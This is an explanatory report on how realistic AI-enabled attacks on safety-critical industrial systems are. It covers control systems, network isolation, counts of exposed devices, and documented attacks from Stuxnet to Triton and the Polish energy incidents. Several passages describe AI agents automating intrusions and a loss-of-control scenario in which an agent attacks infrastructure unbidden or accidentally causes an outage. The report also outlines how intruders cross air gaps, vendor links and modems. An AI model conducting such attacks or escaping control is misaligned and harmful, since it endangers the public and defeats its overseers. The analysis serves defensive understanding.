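# How realistic is remote compromise of safety-critical cyber-physical systems by AI?

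## What is a safety-critical cyber-physical system, and what would remote compromise mean?

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant in which computers sense and control a physical process. Examples include power grids, waterworks, chemical plants, cars, airliners and insulin pumps. Such a system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Remote compromise means gaining unauthorised control of, or influence over, the system without being physically present.

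*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) notes that state hackers cut power in Ukrainian cities and undermined nuclear infrastructure in Iran without using AI. AI models can now write attack code and carry out long stretches of an intrusion, and researchers, government agencies and former officials have published warnings of outcomes ranging from a local water outage to deaths on an enormous scale. Judging those warnings requires precise terms, because "hacked" can mean anything from a stolen password to an explosion.

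### A pump, its controller and its shutdown system

In a simple example, a pump pushes liquid into a closed tank. A sensor measures the pressure in the tank and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and controls pumps, valves or motors. The PLC compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and starts or stops the pump to keep the pressure near that target. During normal operation, this cycle repeats indefinitely without human involvement. Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023), in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call this a control loop and say one cycle can take from milliseconds to minutes.

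The operator sits elsewhere, perhaps in another town, at a screen that shows the pressure, the alarms and the recent history. The operator can also change the set point from this screen, which engineers call a human-machine interface. A company with many pumps spread over a district will use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that lets operators monitor and command many controllers. In one layout that Stouffer and colleagues describe, the control centre collects data from each site at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or every 60 seconds, and the local controllers keep working on their own in between. The operator relies on these readings to know the state of the tank, so if someone falsifies them on their way to the screen, the operator may not see that the tank is in danger.

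Partly for that reason, hazardous sites such as chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors and controllers that shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous. On the tank, it would have its own pressure sensor, logic and means of cutting off the pump, and it would act at a fixed threshold whatever the PLC was doing. Engineers traditionally kept this system physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls. Some newer products combine the two or let them exchange data, which gives operators more information but may also give an intruder a path from one to the other. The tank's last protection is a relief valve, which contains no computer and opens when the pressure gets too high.

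### Office networks and plant networks

The PLC, the operator's screen and the shutdown system are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. The same company's email, files and business servers are information technology (IT). The two have different security constraints. An office can restart a server at short notice, but a plant often has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Its engineers and the equipment's vendor must also both test a software update before anyone installs it, so known flaws can stay unpatched for longer. Many older controllers lack encryption, error logging or even password protection, and may not have enough computing power to support them. Safety also takes priority over security in OT, and Stouffer and colleagues consider any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

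Early OT had little need of such measures because it was isolated. Older plants had an air gap more or less by default, meaning that no network connected them to the outside, and they used specialised hardware and proprietary protocols that few outsiders knew. Plants became connected as businesses wanted live production data, engineers wanted to do maintenance remotely, and cheap standard networking equipment replaced the proprietary kind. Where a connection exists, the main defence is segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and restricting the traffic between them. A well-segmented company puts firewalls and a buffer zone between office and plant so that no traffic passes directly between them, and gives staff separate credentials for each. Some install a one-way gateway. At the opposite extreme are exposed devices, which anyone can reach directly from the public internet.

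### From access to harm

Reports of attacks on infrastructure often run together four outcomes that differ a great deal in difficulty.

| Outcome | In the case of the pump | What the intruder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a network | Someone can read files and move about on the company's computers | A route to the PLC and the ability to command it |
| Control of a device | Someone can alter the PLC's set point or program | Knowledge of which change would matter, and a way past the protections on the process |
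| Physical effect | The pump stops, or the pressure climbs | A path from the altered process to a person |
| Harm to people | The tank bursts beside a worker, or a hospital runs out of water | Nothing further |

Many intrusions end at access because the intruder wants only data. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public announcement dated 5 December, covers campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors and lists phases from reconnaissance to "data exfiltration", the copying of data out of a network. This is serious for the victim, but copying data does not operate physical equipment such as valves.

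To get from the office network to the PLC, an intruder has to cross the segmentation or find a device that somebody left exposed. The intruder also needs different knowledge, since control networks have their own protocols and operating systems. Making a useful change to the controller is harder still, because its memory holds numbers that have meaning only in relation to a particular plant, and changing one at random may do nothing. Some protections at this stage are very simple. For example, Stouffer and colleagues advise plants to leave the physical key on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position unless an engineer is programming them.

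The difficulty of an attack also depends on the physical effect the intruder wants. Stopping the pump is comparatively easy because the protective equipment is designed to stop it, so even a clumsy intrusion can do so by tripping the shutdown system. Bursting the tank is much harder because the pressure has to rise while the safety instrumented system fails to act and the relief valve fails to open, and the intruder cannot send a command to a relief valve.

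Stouffer and colleagues group such non-digital protections into analog gauges and alarms, which show the true state of a process when the screens are wrong; hand-operated valves and breakers; and devices such as regulators, governors and relief valves, which act without an operator. They also note that relying on people has a weakness, because operators react more slowly than automatic controls and may have to drive to a remote site. A tank that takes an hour to overfill leaves time for that drive, but a turbine running too fast may not. Still, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes human operators as "a non-digital barrier between attackers and effects" and a source of resilience during and after an attack. It warns of the danger of replacing them with AI components that attackers can manipulate.

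All these protections guard the tank and the people near it. They do much less for people who depend on what the pump delivers, since a safe shutdown also cuts the supply. The harm to those people depends on how long the outage lasts and what else fails with it. On Stouffer and colleagues' sample scale, a significant disruption at several sites is high impact if restoring them takes a day or more. They also describe how failures can spread between systems, as when the loss of a communications link forces a large generator offline, the imbalance cascades through the grid, and water treatment works lose electricity. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reported that when hackers broke into American water utilities in the summer of 2026, the pressure changed in some towns and officials issued precautionary boil-water notices. The pressure change was a physical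 effect, but it was far short of mass harm.

Switching off the pump makes the tank safe, but an airliner in flight or a ventilator with a patient attached can't be made safe by switching it off. In these systems a physical effect can lead to injury much more directly, so designers have to rely more on redundancy and on keeping intruders away from the controls.

### Three roles for AI

A human attacker who chooses the target and runs the operation can use AI as a tool for parts of the work, such as explaining an unfamiliar device or writing a script. For example, US agencies warned in August 2026 of AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens PLCs, according to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. Such tools can let more people carry out attacks and shorten the time they need.

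In a second role the AI is an agent under orders. An AI agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human help; here a person supplies the goal and the agent does most of the rest. The line between tool and agent is blurred in practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, cite an intrusion disclosed in November 2025 in which the attacker automated 80–90% of the effort and people stepped in only at critical decision points. When they published in February 2026, nobody had reported a real attack that AI conducted from end to end. By December the FBI was describing "agentic attacks" and a broader shift to "largely automated" ones. (The bureau's phrase for the technology is "Super Intelligence". Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting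 U.S. government*, explains that an executive order directs agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", so it implies nothing about how capable the systems are.)

The remaining possibility is that an AI agent attacks without being told to. Bengio and colleagues discuss this as loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They say this would require an AI with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. In assessing the setting, they consider how critical the surrounding systems are (energy grids, for example), what channels the AI can act through, and what permissions it has. A utility that installs an AI agent to help run its grid has already given it much of the access a hacker would have to steal, and segmentation offers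 little protection against an agent already inside with valid credentials. The agent would still have to get past mechanical limits, independent shutdown systems and alert operators. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet operate autonomously for as long as it would require.

### The published scenarios

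*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a scenario like the tank example above. Attackers hack the computers that control a physical process and make components overheat or valves lock, "leading to a buildup of pressure culminating in an explosion". In this scenario, AI makes such attacks more frequent and more destructive, to the point of being "potentially deadly for the billions of people who rely on critical infrastructure". The scenario starts after the attackers have gained control of the device. An explosion would also require the shutdown system and the relief valve to be missing, broken or overwhelmed. Billions of people would be at risk only if the same thing, or a very long outage, happened in a great many places.

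*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a less direct attack on the grid. In its scenario, hacked digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes and cause power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. The attacker needs no access to the power company, but must control a very large number of devices in other people's buildings at the same time. The attack also depends on the grid's protective equipment failing to disconnect the transformers in time. In the companion scenario for water, false sensor readings and interrupted filtration let contaminants into the public supply "undetected", which assumes that nobody finds them by testing the water in some other way. The paper's larger claim is that individuals might cause disruption that only governments could manage before.

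*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* also addresses the threat from small groups. In its scenario, terrorists use future AI systems to attack infrastructure, and they are bolder than states because they have less to fear from retaliation. The paper distinguishes the initial harm, in which infrastructure goes offline or suffers lasting damage, from the eventual impact, which could include "enormous loss of life". The scenario assumes that AI can give terrorists the skills of state hackers, which they have so far lacked.

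The most precise of these scenarios comes from *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It starts from $100 billion in damage and works back to a blackout that would cause it, affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. GovAI estimates that this would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. A rough check supports this estimate. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut power to a little over 200,000 people for several hours, so the scenario involves some 500 times as many people for perhaps thirty times as long. The attackers could either physically damage critical equipment or set off a cascading blackout and sustain it. Either way, they would have to hit dozens to hundreds of targets in a coordinated operation, and GovAI considers that coordination,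 more than any one technical step, to be the main constraint. It considers an attack causing $10 billion in damage to be qualitatively easier.

Vehicles and aircraft get far less detail. *Dark Speculation* (2025) lists "algorithmic interference with air, maritime, or ground transportation systems" as an example of a class of catastrophic risk, alongside manipulation or coordinated failure of the power grid, and treats the size of the possible losses as unknown. The entry doesn't specify how the vehicles would be compromised or give a number of casualties.

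Government warnings are more conditional. The August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers lists "safety incidents" and equipment damage among the things that "could" happen if a PLC is poorly protected. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Leon Panetta, a former US defense secretary, is less guarded. He worries that AI will help adversaries get into sensitive systems faster, cut the power and disable the backups so that the outage lasts. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, lists utilities, communications, healthcare, and logistics and travel as possible targets. He expects an attacker to hit one industry or a few specific targets, because using the best tools on everything at once would waste them.

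Scenarios in which the AI acts on its own tend to be the least specific. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes AI safety research's accounts of losing control as "comparatively vague and a priori". Those accounts start from what a superintelligent system would want and include little about what it would break. Paul Nakasone, former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, gave Axios a more concrete scenario. A state has already broken into systems that supply food or water but doesn't plan to strike yet because it knows the United States would retaliate. It then loses control of the AI agent it is using there, and the agent accidentally causes an outage.

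## How isolated are industrial plants in practice?

Most published scenarios assume that the attacker can already reach the controls. The difficulty of gaining that access varies greatly between plants. US nuclear plants must keep their safety systems out of reach of any outside command, while some US water utilities have had control screens that anyone with a web browser could operate.

### Layers and barriers

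Engineers often describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by function. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) puts the physical process with its sensors and valves at Level 0 and the PLCs that control them at Level 1. Level 2 holds the operators' screens and SCADA software. Level 3 serves the whole site and includes scheduling systems, the workstations engineers use to reprogram controllers, and the historian, a database that records how the process has behaved. The office network sits above these levels, so an intruder who starts there must cross several of them to reach a pump. Attackers often target Level 3 because it connects to the levels above and below it.

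Whether the levels stop an intruder depends on the barriers the owner puts between them. The strictest barrier is an air gap. A remote intruder can't send commands across it, but the owner also can't see live production data remotely, the vendor has to visit to fix a fault, and staff have to carry software updates in by hand.

A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that can physically pass data in only one direction. If it points out of the plant, the office receives live readings but can't send anything back. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, notes that a configuration mistake can't reopen the return path, as it could if software were blocking that path. But a diode controls only the direction of the data, so one that points inward, for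 example to bring in updates, will also let in malicious files.

A firewall allows traffic both ways and filters it by rules. More capable firewalls read the industrial commands inside each message, so they can allow a request to read a pressure but block a command to change it. A firewall works only if its rules are right, its software is up to date and the traffic passes through it. The NCSC therefore recommends combining barriers. The plant would send a copy of its historian one way into a buffer zone, where office staff can query it, and outside vendors would connect to an intermediary in that zone instead of to the controller.

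### Slammer at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer infected a network at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, though nobody had aimed it there. Slammer copied itself to random internet addresses and infected any unpatched server it found running a particular Microsoft database. The plant owner's corporate firewall would have blocked it. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) later explained that a consultant's company had a data line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm came through that line from the consultant's infected server and spread through the corporate network to the plant network.

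Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers didn't know about it. In an order in February 2002, the NRC had also alerted plant owners to connections that bypass their defences. The owner's IT staff handled that order without telling the plant engineers what they had done.

Slammer flooded the network with so much traffic that computers could no longer communicate, but it issued no commands to the plant. Operators lost the safety parameter display, which gathers key readings in one place, for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Operators used both systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, although an NRC spokesman told CBS News that neither formally counted as safety equipment.

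The plant stayed safe partly through luck, because the reactor had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in its vessel head. OODA Loop (2003) reported that the safety display also had an analog backup that the worm couldn't affect. More importantly, Slammer never reached the control and protection functions. In a press release, the NRC (2003) said its regulations require safety-related systems to be isolated or to have "send-only" communication with other systems. Even if the reactor had been running, its automatic protection should therefore have kept working, but its operators would have had fewer instruments, which could have mattered a great deal if something else had gone wrong. The owner afterwards put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks and began to document every outside connection.

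### What the rules require

The NRC has since made cybersecurity a condition of running a nuclear plant. Its rule, 10 CFR 73.54 (eCFR, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*), gave existing plants until November 2009 to submit a security plan for approval. Plants must provide "high assurance" that their safety, security and emergency systems are protected against attacks up to the design basis threat, the most serious attack they are legally required to withstand. They must also protect any supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those systems, have layered defences, assess each modification before making it, and accept periodic inspections.

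In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, petitioned to narrow the rule, 10 CFR 73.54, mainly to equipment that could directly cause core damage or the sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC denied the petition in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. The rule doesn't require one-way links, but US plants have installed them between their most critical networks and the business network. This makes nuclear power the sector whose plants come closest to being literally isolated.

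The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes critical infrastructure protection standards for the power grid. These become binding once the federal energy regulator approves them, and companies that break them can face large fines. The standards apply to the bulk power system, which broadly means transmission lines of 100 kilovolts and above and the larger power stations. Owners rate their control systems as high, medium or low impact. For high- and medium-impact systems, they must define an electronic perimeter, control every point where traffic crosses it, and make remote users log in through an intermediate system. Low-impact sites, which are the majority, have far fewer requirements. The standards allow two-way connections if the owner controls them, and don't require an air gap at any site.

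The NERC standards generally leave out the local networks that distribute power to homes, along with small generators and customers' own equipment. They would not cover the hacked thermostats in the *Superintelligence Strategy* scenario. Each state decides what to require of its local distribution companies, and the requirements differ.

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, including those in chemical plants and factories. An owner who follows it groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and defines the permitted paths between them, known as conduits. Each zone gets a target security level, from 1 for protection against accidental misuse to 4 for protection against well-resourced attackers who know control systems. Another part of the series covers how vendors should develop their products. Customers can require the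 standards by contract and regulators can adopt them, but a factory that ignores them usually breaks no law. The United States had mandatory security rules for high-risk chemical sites, including their computers, until Congress let the programme expire in July 2023.

Small water utilities have the fewest obligations. Since 2018, federal law has required US water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and to prepare an emergency plan. Every five years, they must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so. The law doesn't require a firewall or any other specific protection, and most US water systems are too small for it to apply. In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the instruction after several states and water industry groups sued.

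### Counting exposed devices

Outsiders can't easily judge how well a plant separates its networks, but they can count the industrial devices that respond on the public internet. Scanning services such as Shodan and Censys send messages to addresses across the internet, record which ones reply in an industrial protocol, and sell access to the results. Both defenders and attackers can search these databases. The EPA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) report that they often find water utilities' control screens through such services (EPA and CISA, 2024).

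In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) made one of the most careful counts and found about 150,000 addresses in 175 countries. They started from raw Censys data and accepted an address only if it completed a proper exchange in one of 17 industrial protocols, because an open port alone doesn't prove that a controller is there. Recent commercial figures are similar. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) gives an average of about 134,000 for early 2026, up roughly 4% on 2024, with over 40,000 of them in the United States. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight saw around 180,000 a month during 2025. Rodda and Mavroudis, however, found only 68,243 using Shodan.

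Much of this spread comes from differences in method. For example, the SANS Internet Storm Center compared how many devices using Modbus, a common industrial protocol, three scanning services listed. Censys listed 54,770, Shodan 33,036 and Shadowserver about 6,300.

The totals include honeypots, which are computers that imitate controllers so that researchers and security companies can watch how attackers behave. Mladenov and colleagues estimated that honeypots made up 15% of the apparent industrial systems in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025, and as much as 92% for some protocols. Excluding them would leave between 110,000 and 130,000 real devices. Some honeypots are easy to spot. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, found 42 supposed Rockwell controllers that all reported the same serial number and ran on rented cloud servers, where nobody installs an industrial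 controller. More convincing honeypots are probably still counted as real devices.

A single site can also appear several times. In one US sample, Cheek found that 434 addresses corresponded to 285 likely installations, although the sample wasn't random. Other errors lower the count. Many devices drop off the network and come back, so a month of collection found 2,810 Rockwell controllers in the United States, compared with 1,512 in a single snapshot. Some older models use a protocol that the usual scans miss.

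Even a perfect count would be a poor measure of danger, because you can't tell what a device controls from its industrial protocol. *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)*, an earlier Censys study, examined more than 40,000 exposed American devices. Over half used protocols for building automation, such as heating and lighting, while about 18,000 were more likely to control industrial systems. Censys' researchers have also come across a screen full of valves, pumps and temperatures that belonged to a brewery.

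Some exposed control screens let visitors view a process but not change it. *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* reports that in October 2024 Censys found nearly 400 web-based control screens belonging to US water facilities. Of these, 95 required a login, 264 showed the process to anyone but accepted no commands, and 40 gave any visitor full control. Counting all 400 as open to control would have overstated the number tenfold. The view-only screens were still a problem because an intruder could use them to learn how a plant works. Censys told the EPA, which contacted the utilities through its regional offices, and by May 2025 fewer than 20 of the roughly 300 unprotected screens remained unprotected.

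These counts can't show what share of industrial equipment is exposed, because nobody has a reliable figure for the total. They also miss every plant whose controllers can't be reached directly from the internet but can be reached through its office network. An internet scan could have found nothing exposed on Davis-Besse's plant network just before Slammer infected it.

### Why supposed gaps fail

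Links to the office network are the most common weakness, because some computers can access both the office and control networks. An attacker who takes over an engineering workstation with this access can reach the PLCs. Rodda and Mavroudis describe the usual approach as a "walled garden", in which one boundary protects devices that have little protection of their own. They found exposed controllers running old software with critical flaws that had been public for years. If controllers behind a firewall are as neglected, an intruder who got past it would easily compromise them.

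Malware can cross even a true air gap on removable media. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably crossed on a USB stick. Malware can also get in on a technician's infected laptop when someone plugs it into the production network. The gap still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has no live connection to the malware and has to build in everything it will need beforehand. An AI agent running on a remote server couldn't explore the plant step by step if its only way in were a USB stick.

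Vendors are harder to keep out because plants depend on them for maintenance. NCSC gives the example of a contractor who connects to service one machine and can reach every other device because the network has no internal divisions. A vendor can also set up networks the same way for several customers. TechInformed reported that, after attacks on water utilities in July 2026, the FBI and the EPA found similar third-party network setups at several victims and warned that attackers could reuse a method that had worked once.

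The owner may not know that such a connection exists. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, August 2026) warned that companies whose contractors have remote access "may not realize that their systems are exposed and at risk". According to Greig, Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security firm Frenos, took this as an acknowledgement that most PLC users don't know they are exposed. The agencies didn't estimate how many are unaware.

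Many of these unknown connections are cellular modems. A pumping station or remote well may have no other way to get online, so the utility or its contractor installs one. CISA has warned that these modems may be missing from the owner's records and routine security scans. Cheek calculated from Censys data that two brands of modem accounted for more than a third of 4,131 exposed Rockwell addresses. The controllers were connected behind the modems, so securing only the controllers would still leave the modems as a way in.

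Censys found that about 70% of exposed industrial systems worldwide are on consumer and mobile networks, which makes them difficult to fix even after someone notices them. The public record for a controller on a mobile network often names only the phone company, which has no authority over the equipment, so the utility that runs it may never hear that it is exposed. The water utilities exposed in 2024 were easy to warn because their screens displayed the owner's name and location.

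## What did the attacks that stopped plants or cut power require?

A forgotten modem or a shared workstation may let an attacker reach a plant's controls. The best evidence of what an attacker needs beyond that access comes from the few attacks that had a physical effect and that investigators later described publicly. Seven can be compared, although almost everything known about one comes from a single short passage. They hit a uranium plant, a steel mill, power companies, a refinery and heating systems between 2009 and 2025. None is reported to have killed or injured anyone.

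### Stuxnet and the Natanz centrifuges

The Stuxnet worm sabotaged the fast-spinning centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. It made them run at damaging speeds while operators saw readings that looked normal. A security firm in Belarus found the worm in June 2010, after it had done most of its damage.

*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis by the security company Symantec, found that the worm acted only on controllers connected to a particular arrangement of motor drives, running at the kind of speed a centrifuge needs. It spread to other computers without affecting machinery. Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, but Natanz is the only site with demonstrated physical damage. Stuxnet's creators had to know how that plant was put together, and they would have needed different malware to attack a plant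 with different equipment.

Falliere and colleagues estimated that five to ten core developers worked on Stuxnet for about six months, not counting testers and managers. They also thought the attackers would have needed a copy of the target's control equipment. Sanger (2012), in the New York Times, reported that the United States and Israel ran the operation together and tested the worm on similar centrifuges that Libya had given up. Neither government has acknowledged this. Symantec later identified an older version already circulating in 2007, so the operation lasted years.

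Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), of the Institute for Science and International Security, estimated that Stuxnet may have led Iran to replace about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of those at the plant. Iran installed spares, and the attack did not interrupt any public service.

### A blast furnace in Germany

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) described the steel mill attack in its annual report for 2014. The attackers used deceptive emails to get into the mill's office network and moved from there into the production systems. Control components began to fail, staff couldn't shut down a blast furnace in an orderly way, and the plant suffered massive damage. BSI judged that the attackers understood office computers, the industrial controls and the production process.

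BSI didn't name the mill or the attackers, or say when the attack happened, how long the attackers had been inside, whether they had tested anything, or how long the repairs took. Lee, Assante and Conway (2014), who analysed the case for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, pointed out that the attackers may not have intended the damage. A blast furnace, like an airliner, can't be made safe just by cutting its controls, so an intruder who only meant to look around or cause a stoppage might break something expensive. The case is therefore a warning about such equipment, but it is too thinly documented to show how much skill the damage took.

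### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers switched off substations at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within about half an hour of each other. About 225,000 customers lost power. Each customer is an account, often for a whole household, so the number of people affected was probably higher.

The most detailed public study is by the SANS Institute and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) concludes that the attackers entered the office networks more than six months before the outage and used stolen logins to move into the control networks. They then cut the power through the companies' own control software, much as an operator would. Investigators also found malware on the companies' computers, but it served to gain access and slow the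 repairs, and could not have caused the outage without people operating the controls.

Most of the work was preparation. The three companies used different control software, so the attackers had to learn all three systems. They had also written software to disable communication devices at the substations, so that control rooms couldn't quickly switch the power back on. SANS and E-ISAC had high confidence that the attackers had tested their tools beforehand, probably on matching devices of their own. The two organizations were more impressed by the attackers' ability to study their targets at length and coordinate closely than by any of the tools.

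CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* gives a similar account from an American government team. Company staff told the team that several people had operated the breakers remotely. The attackers also broke into three other organisations without affecting their operations. The team relied on interviews and could not review the technical evidence itself, so some details are less certain than the outage.

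The number of substations lost is unclear. SANS and E-ISAC give a total of at least 27 but suspected that this was too low. One of the three companies, Kyivoblenergo, had reported losing 30 by itself. Kyivoblenergo's outage lasted three hours, and others lasted up to six. Staff restored service by switching to manual operation, but two months later all three companies were still working under constraints. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on the national grid as low. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia's security services shortly after the attack, and the US government has also attributed it to Russian state hackers.

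The attackers who returned in December 2016 tried to automate the attack. *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) reconstructs their movements from logs and other forensic data. They had entered the office network by October, and possibly as early as January. They reached the control network on 1 December and caused the blackout on the night of 17 December. For most of that time they relied on stolen logins and standard techniques that Slowik thought even a junior security tester would recognise. Their malware, known as Crashoverride or Industroyer, was more specialised. It could operate breakers by itself at a preset time, but it needed the right module for the equipment at each site, and someone had to write those modules.

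The attack shut down a substation near Kyiv. The head of the national grid company said the lost 200 megawatts were about a fifth of the capital's night-time consumption, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016), the same official said that engineers had switched the equipment to manual mode, begun restoring power 30 minutes later, and finished within an hour and 15 minutes.

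The attackers had probably intended to do much more damage. The industrial security company Dragos, where Slowik worked, later concluded that the blackout was meant as the first step in an attack on the grid's protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. With the relays disabled, restoring power might have damaged equipment and stretched the outage to months. But according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, the tool for disabling the relays contained errors, and the attackers failed to reach many of the hundreds of control systems they targeted. Slowik doubted that the plan would have caused physical damage even with working code, because grids have other safeguards.

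The more ambitious of the two attacks caused the shorter outage. Nobody has established whether the attackers tested their relay tool on matching equipment, though the errors suggest they didn't test it enough. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, over a campaign that included both blackouts. Security researchers call their group Sandworm.

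### Triton and the last line of defence

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the Petro Rabigh refinery complex in Saudi Arabia offline. The engineers in the control room had noticed nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, according to SEJ's *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. Investigators eventually found malware, later known as Triton, that targeted the plant's safety instrumented system.

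This kind of system would have cut off the pump in the tank example. The attack at Petro Rabigh involved six safety controllers, which handled sensitive equipment including burners, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*. Julian Gutmanis, a contractor who investigated the intrusion, told E&E News that the worst case would have been an explosion and a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide.

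The security company FireEye, which also investigated, reported in 2019 that the attackers had been in the plant's networks for almost a year before they reached the workstation used to program the safety controllers. They installed their malware soon afterwards, which FireEye took as a sign that they had built and tested it earlier. That would have required hardware and software that few people can get. The attackers also had to work out a communication protocol that the controllers' manufacturer, Schneider Electric, had never published. In 2022 the Justice Department unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, for conspiring to install Triton. The indictment did not name the refinery, but Hart Energy noted that earlier reports had identified it as Petro Rabigh.

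The attackers probably didn't mean to stop the plant. According to FireEye, the controllers went into their safe state after a built-in check found a mismatch in the program running on their redundant processors. Purdue cyberTAP, a university cybersecurity training programme, says instead that another safety system detected the changed code. In both accounts, an automatic safeguard stopped the process in response to a mistake by the attackers.

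Triton matters more for safety than the blackouts because it is the first publicly known malware to target a system meant to prevent disasters. FireEye noted that the attackers could have shut down the plant at any time, yet they kept trying to run their own code on the controllers. They had little reason to do that if they only wanted a shutdown, and FireEye had moderate confidence that they were developing the ability to cause physical damage.

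To cause an explosion, the attackers would still have had to make the process itself dangerous, and the plant's mechanical protections would have had to fail. Purdue cyberTAP considers a takeover of the plant's machinery the attackers' most likely next step, but there is no public evidence that they took it.

The shutdown shows that a safety system can fail safely even while someone is tampering with it. But this protection depended on an error by the attackers that the controllers could detect, and better-tested code might not have triggered an alarm. Staff also misread an earlier warning when the safety system stopped the plant in June, and the company called in outside investigators only after it happened again.

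### The heating failure in Lviv

In January 2024, hackers interrupted central heating in part of Lviv, Ukraine, by tampering with the controllers that regulate hot water. Dragos reported that the heating company supplied more than 600 apartment buildings and that repairs took almost two days, in temperatures below freezing.

Ukraine's security service gave The Record a much milder account, saying that the attack affected "more than 600 households" and that the company quickly restored service. An apartment building can hold dozens of households, so the two accounts may differ more than tenfold in how many people lost heat. About 100,000 people live in the district where local media reported the problem, which gives a rough upper limit.

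WIRED's *How Russia-Linked Malware Cut Heat to 600 Ukrainian Buildings in Deep Winter* (2024) reports that the attackers had been in the network for about nine months, since April 2023. Dragos believed they got in through a flaw in a router. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could not confirm this and thought they might instead have got in through devices exposed to the internet. Unit 42 links the malware, FrostyGoop, to Russian actors, but Dragos didn't attribute the attack to a known group.

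FrostyGoop required little engineering compared with Triton. It uses Modbus, the common industrial protocol from the internet scans, which has a public specification. The attackers still had to find the heating controllers and know which values to change. There is no public evidence about whether they practised on the same model of controller. CyberScoop's *Simple ‘FrostyGoop’ malware responsible for turning off Ukrainians’ heat in January attack* presents the case as a sign that industrial systems are becoming easier to attack. The malware's simplicity supports that view, although the attackers' nine months of access may have mattered more. The harm came from exposing people to the cold, which didn't require breaking a boiler or defeating a safety system.

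### Poland's wind farms and heat plants

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, investigated the attacks and described most of them in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that link each site to the grid operator. The operator could no longer see or control the sites remotely, but they kept generating electricity. The attackers had been inside at least some of the farms' networks since 8 December, and they seem to have automated part of the destruction. Many devices still had their default passwords. Where one type of operator's computer had a different password, the attackers failed to guess it and left the machine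 undamaged. They had probably obtained the controllers' software elsewhere beforehand, but CERT Polska didn't establish whether they had tested their changes to it on real devices.

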